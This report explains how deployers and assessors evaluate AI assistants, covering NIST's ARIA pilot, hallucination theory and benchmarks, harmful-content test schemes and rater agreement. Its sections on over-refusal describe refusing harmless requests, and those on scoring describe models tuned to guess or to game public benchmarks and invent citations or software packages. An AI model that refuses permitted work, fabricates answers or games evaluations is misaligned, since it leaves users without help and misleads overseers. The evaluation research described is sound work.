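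A bank might refuse to release any assistant with violations in more than 20% of test conversations. It would reject an assistant with a rate of 29% under one count but accept the same assistant with a rate of 18% under another, so its policy has to specify which count to use.

### From NIST's experiment to a deployer's own test

NIST ran the pilot as research and doesn't intend ARIA for oversight or certification. Deployers who want to run a similar evaluation can now use NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published on 18 September 2026, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation of an application. In August, NIST also released a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation), with comments open until 6 October. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes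 the framework as a four-stage method for organisations to build their own evaluations in place of "one-size-fits-all tests". These evaluations should still produce repeatable evidence, according to a summary by the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC, 2026). *Real-World AI Evaluation Design and Planning* (Briggs, Westling and Skeadas) also proposes activities for testing a system where people will use it, including field tests and red teaming.

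For the bank's customer assistant, such a test might begin with a list of the questions customers ask most often and the mistakes that would cost them most. The bank could then have 40 customers of different ages use the assistant to try to find out what an overdraft would cost them, and afterwards ask each person what the fee was. If the assistant gave the right fee in 38 conversations but only 30 of those customers could repeat it correctly, the bank would have found eight misunderstandings that checking the text would not reveal.

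In Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, the AI Verify Foundation and the Infocomm Media Development Authority paired organisations that had deployed generative AI with specialist testing firms to share the work of assessment. This helps because a deployer such as a hospital knows which errors are dangerous, and the testing firm knows how to find them. It also gives the hospital a tester who did not build the product, which is part of what bank supervisors mean by "effective challenge".

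Assessors can also study real use once a system is in service, which NIST covers in a separate report on monitoring, NIST AI 800-4. Monitoring removes the artificial setting, since the users are real customers with real problems. It can also detect changes, such as doctors who check every note in January and hardly any by June. But the hospital also needs a test before release, because with monitoring alone, patients face the risk before the hospital learns anything, and its records will mostly contain the errors that somebody noticed.

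### Cost and small samples

Testing in context is expensive. The published ARIA scores drew on 51 red teamers, 19 field testers, and annotators who did all their work by hand. If 5,000 companies build products on one model and each spends $20,000 on a test of this kind, the total is $100 million, far more than a developer would need to spend to test the model once. A major update to the model could then make many of the companies' results outdated.

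Defenders can reply that most of the 5,000 products don't need such a test. A florist whose chatbot suggests bouquets can try it out for an afternoon. A hospital that uses AI to record doses should do much more testing, and it already pays staff to check new equipment. Schwartz and colleagues also expect to automate part of the annotation once they have validated it, and to build shared libraries of test scenarios. This reply works well for organisations that know which of their systems are dangerous, but it doesn't help a small clinic that has a dangerous system and no money to test it.

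Small samples are a harder problem. If none of 19 field testers encounters a serious error, the true rate could still be as high as about 15%. If each tester has one conversation, an error that occurs in one conversation out of 1,000 has only a 2% chance of appearing. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) envisaged a much larger evaluation after the pilot, but even 1,000 testers with one conversation each would miss such an error more than a third of the time.

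Field tests are better at revealing kinds of failure than at measuring how often they occur. Five or ten people may be enough to show that customers confuse an overdraft fee with an interest rate. The bank can then write 500 scripted prompts about these terms to measure how often the assistant's wording could cause this confusion. Until they have a way to express uncertainty, Greenberg and colleagues similarly consider the index more suitable for describing an application than for comparing it with others.

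### Stand-in tasks and scores that can't be compared

The stand-in tasks are the most awkward part of ARIA, because they remove much of the context that the programme is supposed to capture. Developers put much effort into stopping models from revealing how to make weapons, and very little into stopping them from revealing how a television series ends. An application could therefore leak spoilers constantly and still protect medical records well, or the reverse. People trying to steal bank details will also try harder than volunteers trying to get spoilers.

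NIST chose stand-ins partly because it can't ethically give volunteers real secrets to steal, and partly because a fixed task lets it repeat a test under the same conditions. It has used stand-ins since 1996 to evaluate speaker-recognition software without setting up every test in a bank or a call centre. But the software in those tests still had to recognise voices, as it would in a bank, whereas a spoiler is only analogous to a medical record. Schwartz and colleagues accept that NIST has to establish in each round of testing whether its scenarios approximate the real risks. Until it does, the pilot's scores are evidence only about the television, meal and travel tasks it tested. A deployer needs stand-ins less because it can test its own product on its own task, although NIST describes even field testing as taking place in "pseudo-real world conditions".

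The remaining objection is that nobody can use the results to choose between products. One vendor may have tested its tool with junior doctors in a quiet clinic, and another with nurses in an emergency department. Even a single vendor's result may not hold from one hospital to the next. A regulator can't set a pass mark for scores like these, and NIST doesn't propose one.

Comparable scores also have problems. In a comment on a recent NIST draft, Corporate Compliance Insights warns that developers can tune a model to do well on a public benchmark without making it more useful. It is harder to tune a product to the unpredictable questions of real users. The hospital can also make its own comparison by having the same doctors try both tools on the same recorded consultations. In GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated*, Mark Przybocki of NIST discusses the need to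 balance general evaluations with context-specific ones. The hospital's comparison would be a reasonable balance for a buyer, but a regulator responsible for 300 hospitals would still have 300 separate results and no good way to rank them.

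## Whether hallucination can be measured like a prediction error

To validate its chat assistant the way it validates its credit model, a bank needs an error rate for the assistant. The bank's validators can add hallucination to their existing work if it has a stable rate that different people can measure. If the rate depends mostly on who defines and counts the errors, the validators need separate guidance before they can make much use of it.

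"Hallucination", like NIST's "confabulation", covers several failures that graders detect in different ways. An answer may be factually wrong, depart from a document the model had to work from, or cite a source that doesn't exist.

### How graders find each kind

For a short question with one right answer, a grader can compare the model's reply with an answer key. Long answers are harder to grade, partly because the error rate depends on the unit being counted. If an assistant writes a 20-sentence biography and gets one date wrong, the error rate is 5% by sentence but 100% by biography. The grader also has to decide whether a sentence like "colleagues admired her" is a factual claim.

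The grader needs only the document to find where an answer departs from it, but an answer that is faithful to the document can still be false. If the bank's fee schedule still lists $25 after the fee has risen to $30, an assistant that answers $25 has followed the document and misinformed the customer. An answer of $30 would be correct even though the document doesn't support it.

Vectara, a company that sells document-search software, tests for hallucination by having models summarise a private set of articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* describes the company's two automatic graders. The older one is a specialised detection model. The newer one, FaithJudge, is a language model that judges each text using examples of hallucinations that people have labelled. Both graders can make mistakes, so the hallucination rate they produce partly reflects their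 own errors.

A grader checking a citation can ask whether the source exists and whether it supports the claim. A catalogue search is usually enough to answer the first question, but someone has to read the source to answer the second. The European Broadcasting Union and the BBC list "hallucinated sources or links" separately from inaccurate attribution in their toolkit on AI answers about news. No widely accepted metric or dataset covers every kind of hallucination, according to *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models* (2025).

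### Why a model can learn from true statements and produce false ones

Developers first fit a model to a huge collection of text. This stage, *pretraining*, produces a *base model* that can continue a text plausibly. In *post-training*, they adjust it to behave as an assistant. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining would lead to false statements even if every sentence in the training text were true.

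They compare two tasks. One is to generate a statement. The other is to look at a statement and answer yes or no to the question "Is this valid?" The test for the second task consists half of valid statements from the training distribution and half of errors picked at random. Any base model can take this test, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It counts as answering yes when that probability is above a threshold of 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Kalai and colleagues then prove that

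generation error rate ≥ 2 × yes-or-no error rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| is the number of valid statements, so |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The last term, δ, measures *miscalibration*, the difference between how often the model's statements pass the threshold and how often statements from the training distribution do.

For example, suppose a model has learned the birthdays of 80 people out of 100, has no information about the other 20, and always gives a date when asked. Each person has 364 possible wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364. For the 20 unknown birthdays, the model spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold, so the model rejects the true date along with the false ones. It therefore misclassifies a fifth of the true statements and none of the false ones, which is 10% of the whole test.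 The model is calibrated, so δ is zero, and the bound on its error rate in generating birthdays is at least 2 × 10% − 1/364, or about 19.7%. The actual rate is 19.9%, because almost all of its 20 guesses are wrong.

A second result is that, for facts that follow no pattern, such as birthdays, a base model's hallucination rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning comes from Alan Turing's method for estimating how much of a population a sample has missed. If many facts appear only once, many others probably don't appear at all.

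The guaranteed 20% is approximate because the exact theorem subtracts several corrections. The largest is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. With a million examples, this correction is about 12 percentage points, which lowers the guarantee to about 8%. With 100 million, it is 1.5 points, and the guarantee is about 18%.

### What the bound leaves open

The proof assumes error-free training data. This is unrealistic, but Kalai and colleagues expect errors in the data to increase the model's error rate. The bound is informative only if the base model is reasonably calibrated, which is plausible because the usual training objective pushes the miscalibration term δ towards zero. The result on arbitrary facts also assumes that there is only one way to write each fact.

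Post-training can break the calibration, so the bound doesn't show that finished assistants must hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a system that uses a database of answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would never hallucinate, but it wouldn't be very useful. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, also says that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can decline to answer when it is uncertain.

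A validator also can't calculate an assistant's error rate from the bound. The bank would need to know how often each relevant fact appeared in the vendor's training data, and how far post-training had changed the model. The result on arbitrary facts doesn't explain every kind of hallucination either. A published article usually appears in many places, such as journal websites and its author's CV, so few references should appear only once in the training data. Yet models have often invented references. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a version of the work published in *Nature*, suggests that this may happen because a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

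For an assessor, the proof's most important limit is that it begins with statements already sorted into valid ones and errors. The bank's two graders disagreed about how to do that sorting. Kalai and colleagues assume it has been done to avoid arguing over definitions. An earlier framework by Kalai and Santosh Vempala defines a "fact" as anything that belongs to the source of the training documents, as *Innovation* (2026) explains. If the source is Wikipedia, a true statement that Wikipedia lacks counts as a hallucination.

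### Wrong answers and missing answers

Kalai and colleagues' other argument, which matters more for choosing a metric, is that hallucinations survive post-training because of how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An unsure model can only gain by guessing, so developers who select models by these scores will favour the ones that guess.

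Suppose system A answers all 100 questions on a test and gets 60 right, while system B answers 50, gets 48 right and declines the rest. A has the higher accuracy. But if each wrong answer loses one point, A scores 20 and B scores 46. A scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about a third of a point. A penalty that small might be reasonable for a tool that suggests film titles, but it is much too lenient for one that records drug doses.

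On SimpleQA, a benchmark of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered slightly more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed in 2025, only one gave any credit for admitting uncertainty.

The *Nature* article also reports a test of a simple remedy on four leading models. Each model answered every question twice, checked whether its two answers agreed, and declined to answer if they didn't. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, wrong answers fell from 28% of the questions to 9%, but right answers also fell, from 71% to 61%. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected the remedy, but with a one-point penalty for each wrong answer, the model's score rose from 0.43 to 0.52 per question.

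Kalai and colleagues propose that testers state the penalty for mistakes in the question itself. A tester who wants a model to answer only when it is more than 75% sure should deduct three points for each mistake, because a model that is exactly 75% sure would then gain nothing on average by answering. At penalties of three and nine points, all four models scored below zero without the remedy, so they would have done better to decline every question. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and Kalai and colleagues accept that the right one depends on the use and that real users rarely state one.

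### What tests in 2026 found

The company Artificial Analysis runs a benchmark of factual knowledge in business, law, health and other fields. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score on the current version. It answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, is 67, so it gets about 12% wrong.

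Artificial Analysis calculates its hallucination rate differently from the 12% figure, dividing wrong answers by all the answers that were not correct, including partial answers and refusals. For Claude Fable 5.2, that is about 12 out of 21, or more than half. The lowest rate is 4%, for versions of Google's Gemini 4, and the next lowest is 8%, for a very small model called LFM3-1.7B. A model that can answer few questions correctly can still get a low rate by declining most of them. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, whereas a bank's customers are more affected by the share of all answers that are wrong.

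*KGHaluBench* (2026) reports an example of the same effect. Two older open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, each gave responses that matched the facts for 38.8% of the questions, but Llama hallucinated on 30% and Gemma on 58.7%. The rates differed because Llama declined to answer much more often, so accuracy alone would not have predicted the gap.

A model's hallucination rate can differ greatly from one set of questions to another. HalluHard, a benchmark from early 2026, has 950 opening questions about law, research, medical guidelines and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best system tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, hallucinated in about 30% of cases, compared with about 60% without search. On SimpleQA, the same model got about 30% of the questions wrong in Kalai and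 colleagues' baseline test. Newer models would probably do better on both benchmarks, but their two rates would still differ.

The hallucination rate also depends on how a question is worded. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested models on concepts that don't exist. The models hallucinated 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. A customer who asks "What does the Gold Saver bonus pay?" may therefore be more likely to get an invented answer than one who first asks whether the bonus exists.

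The narrowest range comes from a test of how often models invent software packages, which are bundles of code that programmers download by name. These inventions are dangerous because an attacker can publish malicious code under the same name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) reports results for five models, with about 40,000 responses from each. Depending on the model, between 3.63% and 5.02% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and the best model did about as well as the best one from 2024.

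Even here, the models' ranking depends on the unit of measurement. GPT-5.4-mini was worst by the share of package mentions that were invented (5.02%) but best by the share of responses that contained an invented package (2.15%). It refused 31.5% of the prompts, and a refusal can't contain an invented package. Excluding refusals, about 3.1% of its responses contained one.

A hallucination rate may also be published without the information needed to interpret it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a hallucination rate of 4.2%, changed the figure to 2% that afternoon, and later changed it back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact version, setup and run, which is large relative to a 4.2% rate. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that OpenAI's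 technical document did not give the number of test questions. The 95% confidence interval for a rate of 4.2% would be about 2% to 8% with 200 questions and 3.8% to 4.6% with 10,000.

Hallucination may still have a stable rate despite these differences. A credit model's errors also depend on which borrowers it scores, but banks can still measure them. When Artificial Analysis compared its public and private questions across 86 models, the net scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. So new questions of the same kind, with the same scoring rule, gave almost the same result. But when the company removed questions that had become too easy, most models' scores fell although the models hadn't changed. A rate that is stable for one set of questions can therefore be a poor guide to a deployment where customers ask different ones.

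### Errors in products people use

Public broadcasters ran one of the largest studies of AI products in use, the European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025). Twenty-two organisations in 18 countries tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Professional journalists judged more than 3,000 answers to questions about the news, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. The journalists assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, and whether the assistant separated opinion from fact.

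The headline result was that 45% of the answers had at least one significant issue. An answer could fail by leaving out context, so this is not a hallucination rate. Sourcing was the most common significant issue, at 31%, according to the EBU and BBC. Major accuracy problems affected 20% of the answers, but that figure includes outdated information as well as invented details. Including minor problems raises the total to 81%, according to The News International's *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The error rate for the same set of answers can therefore range from 20% to 81%, depending on what the reader counts as an error.

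Gemini had significant sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, while each of the other three assistants had them in less than 25%. The assistants have changed since 2025, so these figures are probably poor estimates of today's rates. The broadcasters also chose the questions, so the results don't show how often ordinary users received a wrong answer.

Legal research tools should be easier to assess because they search a database of real cases and statutes. In 2024, Varun Magesh and colleagues at Stanford and Yale put just over 200 legal questions to three commercial tools. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), they counted an answer as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that didn't support it. Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each hallucinated on about 17% of the questions, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research on about 33%.

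The two tools that hallucinated on 17% of questions differed in reliability. Ask Practical Law AI failed to give a complete answer to more than 60% of the questions, so more than 40% of its completed answers were hallucinations, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. The study's hallucination rate also combines false statements of law with unsupported citations. A law firm might want to know the two rates separately, because a partner who reads every cited case will catch a bad citation more easily than an error in a summary with no citation.

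### What court cases can't show

Courts and tribunals have dealt with both invented sources and bad advice. In *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers in a New York federal court filed a brief that cited six decisions ChatGPT had made up. In June 2023 the judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a death in the family. The chatbot told him he could claim the discount after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy page. In February 2024 a British Columbia tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay him about C$812.

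Many similar cases have followed, and a public database that the researcher Damien Charlotin maintains listed several hundred court decisions about invented material by the end of 2025. Calculating a rate would also require the number of filings for which lawyers used AI, and nobody has a reliable count of those. Suppose such a database lists 600 filings with invented citations. The rate would be 1% if lawyers used AI for 60,000 filings, but 0.01% if they used it for six million.

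The count of 600 would also be too low, because it would include only the fabrications that an opponent or a judge noticed and a court wrote about. If the count doubled in a year, models might have become worse, lawyers might have used them more, or judges might have started checking more citations. If use had quadrupled while incidents doubled, the rate per AI-assisted filing would have halved.

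Incident records are better evidence of consequences than benchmarks, which can't show that an invented court case may lead to a $5,000 fine or that a company may have to pay for its chatbot's mistake. A validator could use these records to decide which errors to test for, then estimate their frequency from a random sample of the organisation's own conversations.

### The closest thing to an error rate

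Counting invented sources comes closest to measuring an ordinary error rate, provided there is a complete list of real sources to check against. Suppose the bank's branch assistant cites its 1,200 internal policy documents by number. In a month, it gives 10,000 answers containing 24,000 citations, 120 of which (0.5%) are to documents that don't exist. Anyone who checks the citations against the bank's document list will get the same count. The bank still has to decide in advance whether to report errors per citation or per answer, and how to treat refusals. For citations to books or court decisions, it would also need a rule for real sources with small mistakes in their titles.

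Short factual questions with agreed answers come next. Departures from a document follow, where graders have a fixed text but may disagree about what it implies. The rate of falsehoods in long, open-ended answers is least like an ordinary error rate. Existing validation methods can handle the first two with few changes. For the others, validators first need a written definition of an error and evidence that different graders apply it in the same way.

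The form of hallucination that is easiest to measure is also the easiest to prevent. The bank's software could check every document number and block any answer that cites a document that doesn't exist. The measured rate would fall to zero, but the assistant could still cite a real policy for a rule that the policy doesn't contain.

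## Whether assessors agree on what is harmful content

Whether a reply counts as harmful content depends on a rule and on the person who applies it. When a customer complains that a bank's AI assistant gave her a degrading reply about her debts, the bank can't look up the right answer, as it could if the assistant had misquoted a fee. If different people get similar results from the same rule, an assessor can report a rate of harmful content much as a validator reports a default rate. Otherwise, the rate depends on who did the rating.

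NIST's generative AI profile names categories such as hateful or violent content, but an assessor needs to make four more decisions before testing for them. To test for encouragement of self-harm, for example, the assessor has to decide whether the definition includes encouraging someone to smoke, and whether the prompts should ask for harmful advice bluntly or disguise the request as research. The assessor also has to decide whether the grading rule lets a character in a story say things the assistant may not, and how many bad replies are too many. Changing any of these decisions can change the result for the same system.

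### Two schemes with fixed rules

AILuminate, one of the best-known tests, is run by MLCommons, a nonprofit consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It covers general-purpose chatbots in English and French, with Chinese and Hindi versions in development. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *AILuminate*. The main official alternative is GB/T 45654-2025, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from China's State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration. It took effect on 1 November 2025, applies to services for the public in China, and supports the government's registration of those services.

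| | AILuminate 1.0 | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of harm | 12 hazards | 31 risks |
| Test questions | 12,000 hidden prompts, 1,000 per hazard, plus 12,000 for practice | A bank of at least 2,000, updated at least monthly |
| Grading | A secret group of language models | People check at least 1,000 answers, and software at least 1,000 |
| Threshold | Five grades, from Poor to Excellent | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks |
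| Harmful requests refused | Not scored separately | At least 95% of a sample of 300 or more |
| Harmless requests refused | Not scored | At most 5% of a sample of 300 or more |

Most AILuminate grades are relative. MLCommons takes the two best-scoring open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters and uses the worse of their two scores as the reference. If the reference breaks the rules in 2% of its replies, a system with a rate of 1% or less is Very Good, one between 1% and 3% is Good, and one at 6% or more is Poor, with Fair in between. Only Excellent has a fixed threshold, 0.1%, which allows 12 bad replies in 12,000. If better open models later bring the reference down to 1%, an unchanged system with a rate of 2% drops from Good to Fair.

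The Chinese standard sets an absolute threshold, a 90% pass rate, but the provider can write the questions itself. The pass rate is in the main text, while the sizes of the question banks and samples and the limits on refusals are in an appendix marked "for reference". Sampling error is a minor problem, since a service with a true pass rate of 88% would pass a test of 1,000 independent questions only about 3% of the time. The choice of questions matters much more, because a worse service could pass if its provider used easier questions.

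An average score can also hide complete failure on particular risks. Under the appendix, a question bank should include at least 50 questions on each of 17 risks and at least 20 on each of the others. If four risks had 50 questions each in a bank of 2,000, a service could fail every question about them, pass all the rest and still score 90%. AILuminate publishes a grade for each hazard as well as an overall one, so a buyer would see such a failure.

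MLCommons keeps the official prompts for its AILuminate benchmark secret so that developers can't train on them, and the graders secret so that developers can't use them as filters. Only a tenth of the practice prompts are public. Other assessors can therefore read the definitions and disagree with them, but they can't independently repeat the grading.

### What the authors decided

Some replies would pass under one scheme and fail under the other. AILuminate allows replies that demean people for their profession or political affiliation, but not for sensitive personal characteristics. The Chinese standard lists discrimination by occupation as a risk, so a vicious joke about lawyers could pass under AILuminate and fail under the Chinese standard. The Chinese standard's first group of risks is content that violates "socialist core values", which includes harming the national image. AILuminate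 has no such category, but it has one for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which the Chinese standard doesn't list separately.

AILuminate and the Chinese list also treat advice differently. AILuminate's graders check whether medical, legal, financial or electoral advice comes with a disclaimer, and ignore whether the advice is true. A response that gives the wrong dose therefore passes if it includes a warning to consult a doctor, while one that gives the correct dose without a warning fails. The Chinese list counts grossly inaccurate content as a risk for services such as medical information.

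Deciding what counts as harmful content is a value judgment that measurement cannot settle. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that an international team wrote AILuminate's guidelines in line with US cultural norms, and that there was no public comment period. In China, the state set the categories, but each provider has to write the criteria for recognising them. Two Chinese providers could therefore follow the standard and still disagree about whether an answer harms the national image.

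### Agreement beyond chance

Even with the rule in place, people may apply it differently. Suppose two annotators read the same 1,000 outputs and each flags 50 as harmful, but only 25 of these are the same. Each also flags 25 that the other accepts, and both accept the remaining 925. They therefore agree on 950 outputs, or 95%.

That sounds excellent, but most outputs are harmless and both annotators rarely flag anything. If each had flagged 5% at random, both would have flagged 0.25% of the outputs and both would have accepted 90.25%, for an agreement of 90.5%. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by asking how much of the possible improvement over chance the annotators achieved:

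kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.95 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) ≈ 0.47

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa depends partly on how common harmful outputs are. If each annotator had flagged 500 outputs and they had still disagreed about 50, raw agreement would again be 95%, but kappa would be 0.90. So kappas from tests with very different rates of harm are hard to compare.

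Both annotators in the first example would report that 5% of outputs are harmful. That may be enough for a bank that only wants to know whether the rate has gone up. But a bank that wants to block the harmful outputs needs to know which ones they are, and the annotators agree on only half of the outputs that each flagged.

### Raters from different places

MLCommons has also started to test how judgements vary between cultures. In *Pluralis v0.1*, Parrish, Shinde and colleagues (2026) collected 6,448 prompts from Bangladesh, India, Korea, Pakistan, Singapore and Taiwan. Each pairs an ordinary question with an ordinary image, such as "Should I gift this?" with a picture of a clock. In Chinese, "giving a clock" sounds almost like "attending a funeral". A reply that recommends the gift is safe but culturally inappropriate, so raters judged safety and appropriateness separately.

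Three local raters judged each reply in a sample. The researchers measured agreement with *Krippendorff's alpha*, which is similar to kappa but works for more than two raters. Alpha was above 0.91 in Bangladesh and Singapore, but between 0.35 and 0.65 in India, Pakistan and Taiwan. In Korea it was above 0.9 for English prompts and about 0.5 for Korean ones.

Nine people from an outside company rated the English prompts and nine of the researchers rated the Korean ones, so the Korean result may reflect the difference in raters rather than language. The high agreement in Singapore may not extend to the whole country, because the raters came from Malay and Tamil groups and none came from the Chinese majority.

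Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, looked for the same effect in existing data. Out of 1,062 candidate records, they found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about the raters. They grouped the raters' countries into cultural zones based on the World Values Survey. In six of the eight datasets, knowing a rater's zone helped to predict the ratings even after they had accounted for age, gender and, where available, ethnicity.

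They also divided countries into four broader groups, by whether people hold more traditional or secular values and whether they value survival or self-expression more. In most of the datasets that allowed this comparison, there were probably some items, roughly 10% of the total, that a majority in exactly one group would consider unsafe. For example, all five raters from one group objected to a comment attacking the Roman Catholic Church, but none of the eight from another did.

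The 10% figure is a rough estimate. The analysis included groups with as few as three raters, so some of the apparent differences must be due to chance. With a stricter probability threshold, the share fell to about 3%. Several of the datasets contain social media comments or other text not written by a model, so the share could be different for a chat assistant's replies.

### Noise or information

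Some researchers treat disagreement as noise that arises when annotators get tired, misread instructions, or rate the user's offensive question instead of the model's reply. Ghosh and colleagues tell raters to apply the policy regardless of their own beliefs, so flagging a reply merely because it is distasteful counts as a mistake. They settle disagreements by a majority vote of three, and propose clearer guidelines and more meetings with annotators to reduce disagreement.

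Some researchers think disagreement among raters can show whom the content harms. *Just a strange pic* (2025) takes this approach in studying how people from different backgrounds rate AI-generated images. Supporters of the approach object particularly to majority votes. If a reply insults a community that only two of ten raters belong to, both can flag it and still be outvoted eight to two. Training those two to vote with the others would raise kappa, a measure of agreement between raters, without making the reply less insulting.

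Raters may disagree because of careless errors or because their values differ. Careless errors should be about equally common among raters from every background, and clearer instructions should reduce them. Differences in values should follow raters' backgrounds and persist after training. Saakyan and colleagues found the second pattern, but it was weak. Accounting for cultural zone reduced the unexplained variation between raters by only 4.6% on average across all eight datasets. Raters from the same part of the world, and of similar age and gender, still differed a great deal in how strictly they judged.

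Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, more usefully divide the causes of disagreement between annotators into three. Annotators may misunderstand the task and need training. The policy may be ambiguous, for instance about quoting offensive language in a lesson, so its author should rewrite it. Or annotators may have different values, so the organisation has to decide whose views count. To tell these causes apart, the researchers fit a simple model to each annotator's past labels, which shows which subjects lead that person to flag a text. They accept that the causes overlap, because rewriting an ambiguous rule often means choosing between values.

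This division resolves much of the dispute, since each side is right about some of the disagreements, but it doesn't determine what to report. Suppose a majority in every group flags 40 of 1,000 replies, and a majority in only one group flags another 60. The rate of harmful content is 4% if every group has to object and 10% if one is enough. Better training can't settle which figure to use, but an assessor can publish both.

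Agreement also depends on the kind of content, and is probably highest for child sexual abuse, instructions for making weapons of mass destruction, and direct encouragement of suicide. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a safety index in December that covers only harms like these, which almost everyone condemns. The index leaves out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right response to them is a matter of judgement. Agreement is likely to be lower for insults, stereotypes, religion and sexuality, where local norms differ most.

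The evidence for this ranking is indirect, since Parrish and colleagues report agreement by country and language but not by type of harm. Assessors who agree that something is wrong may still disagree about particular replies. MLCommons brought in psychiatric specialists from Stanford because ordinary annotators may miss replies that are dangerous to a suicidal person. The contested categories may matter more than the obvious ones for a bank's assistant, which is more likely to insult a customer than to explain how to make nerve gas.

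### Automated graders compared with people

People can't read every reply in a large test, so most schemes use language models as graders, and some comparisons with human graders are encouraging. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), three people and two models scored the severity of harm in 80 samples. For final replies, the models' scores had an average correlation of 0.82 with people's, slightly higher than the 0.78 between people. But the sample was small and deliberately balanced, so it doesn't show how well the models would grade when harmful replies are rare.

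In larger comparisons, graders wrongly flagged safe replies far more often than they missed unsafe ones. In *SARSteer* (2025), a study of audio models, people judged 500 replies without seeing the grader's verdicts. The grader agreed with them on 90.8%, with a kappa of 0.81. It wrongly flagged 43 of the 314 safe replies and missed three of the 186 unsafe ones. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of assistants that remember past conversations, a person considered 177 of 855 replies unsafe, while the grader flagged 287.

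When harm is rare, a grader that rarely misses harmful content can still greatly overstate how common it is, because false alarms can outnumber correct flags. Suppose a bank used a grader with the *SARSteer* error rates on 10,000 replies, of which 100 were harmful. The grader would catch about 98 of them and wrongly flag about 1,360 others, so the bank would report a harm rate of 14.5% instead of 1%.

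False alarms also make systems look more alike. Suppose a system breaks AILuminate's rules in 2% of its replies and the reference does so in 1%. The ratio is 2, so the system should get a Fair. If the grader catches every violation but also flags 3% of acceptable replies, the measured rates become about 4.9% and 4.0%, and the system gets a Good. Ghosh and colleagues consider grader error the largest source of uncertainty in AILuminate's scores, but argue that using the same grader for the reference greatly reduces the effect on grades. Using the same grader removes some of the bias but doesn't restore the true ratio.

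Other graders mostly make the opposite mistake and miss violations. *UDHRBench* (2026) compared four models' judgments of replies about human rights with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by up to 20 to 1, and its own safety filter often blocked it from judging the worst replies. For *Pluralis*, Parrish and colleagues combined several models to reduce false alarms, but on systems with few violations the combined grader missed 61–68% of those that people had found. The uncertainty was so large that each system's grade could fall in at least two of the three bands.

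An assessor who knows a grader's error rates can correct for them, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) proposes a method for doing so. The simplest version subtracts the false-alarm rate from the measured rate, then divides by the difference between the grader's detection and false-alarm rates. For the bank, this recovers the true 1%. But if the bank believed the false-alarm rate was 12.7% when it was 13.7%, the corrected figure would be about 2%. A bank that expects very little harmful content therefore needs people to check a large sample of both flagged and unflagged replies.

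Automated graders also can't yet replace a varied group of people. Saakyan and colleagues asked four fairly small language models to predict the majority verdict of each cultural group. On the dataset with raters from all four groups, the models did not consistently beat a rule that called everything unsafe. Larger models might do better. Small models were more useful for finding items the groups were likely to disagree on, so an assessor could use them to choose which replies people should review.

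### Refusing too much

The opposite error is *over-refusal*, when a system refuses a harmless request. If a customer asks the bank's assistant how phone scams work and it declines because the question mentions fraud, the customer may be easier to scam. AILuminate counts only replies that break its rules, so a chatbot that refused everything would be rated Excellent. MLCommons discourages developers from tuning their systems to refuse the tested topics and may exclude those that do.

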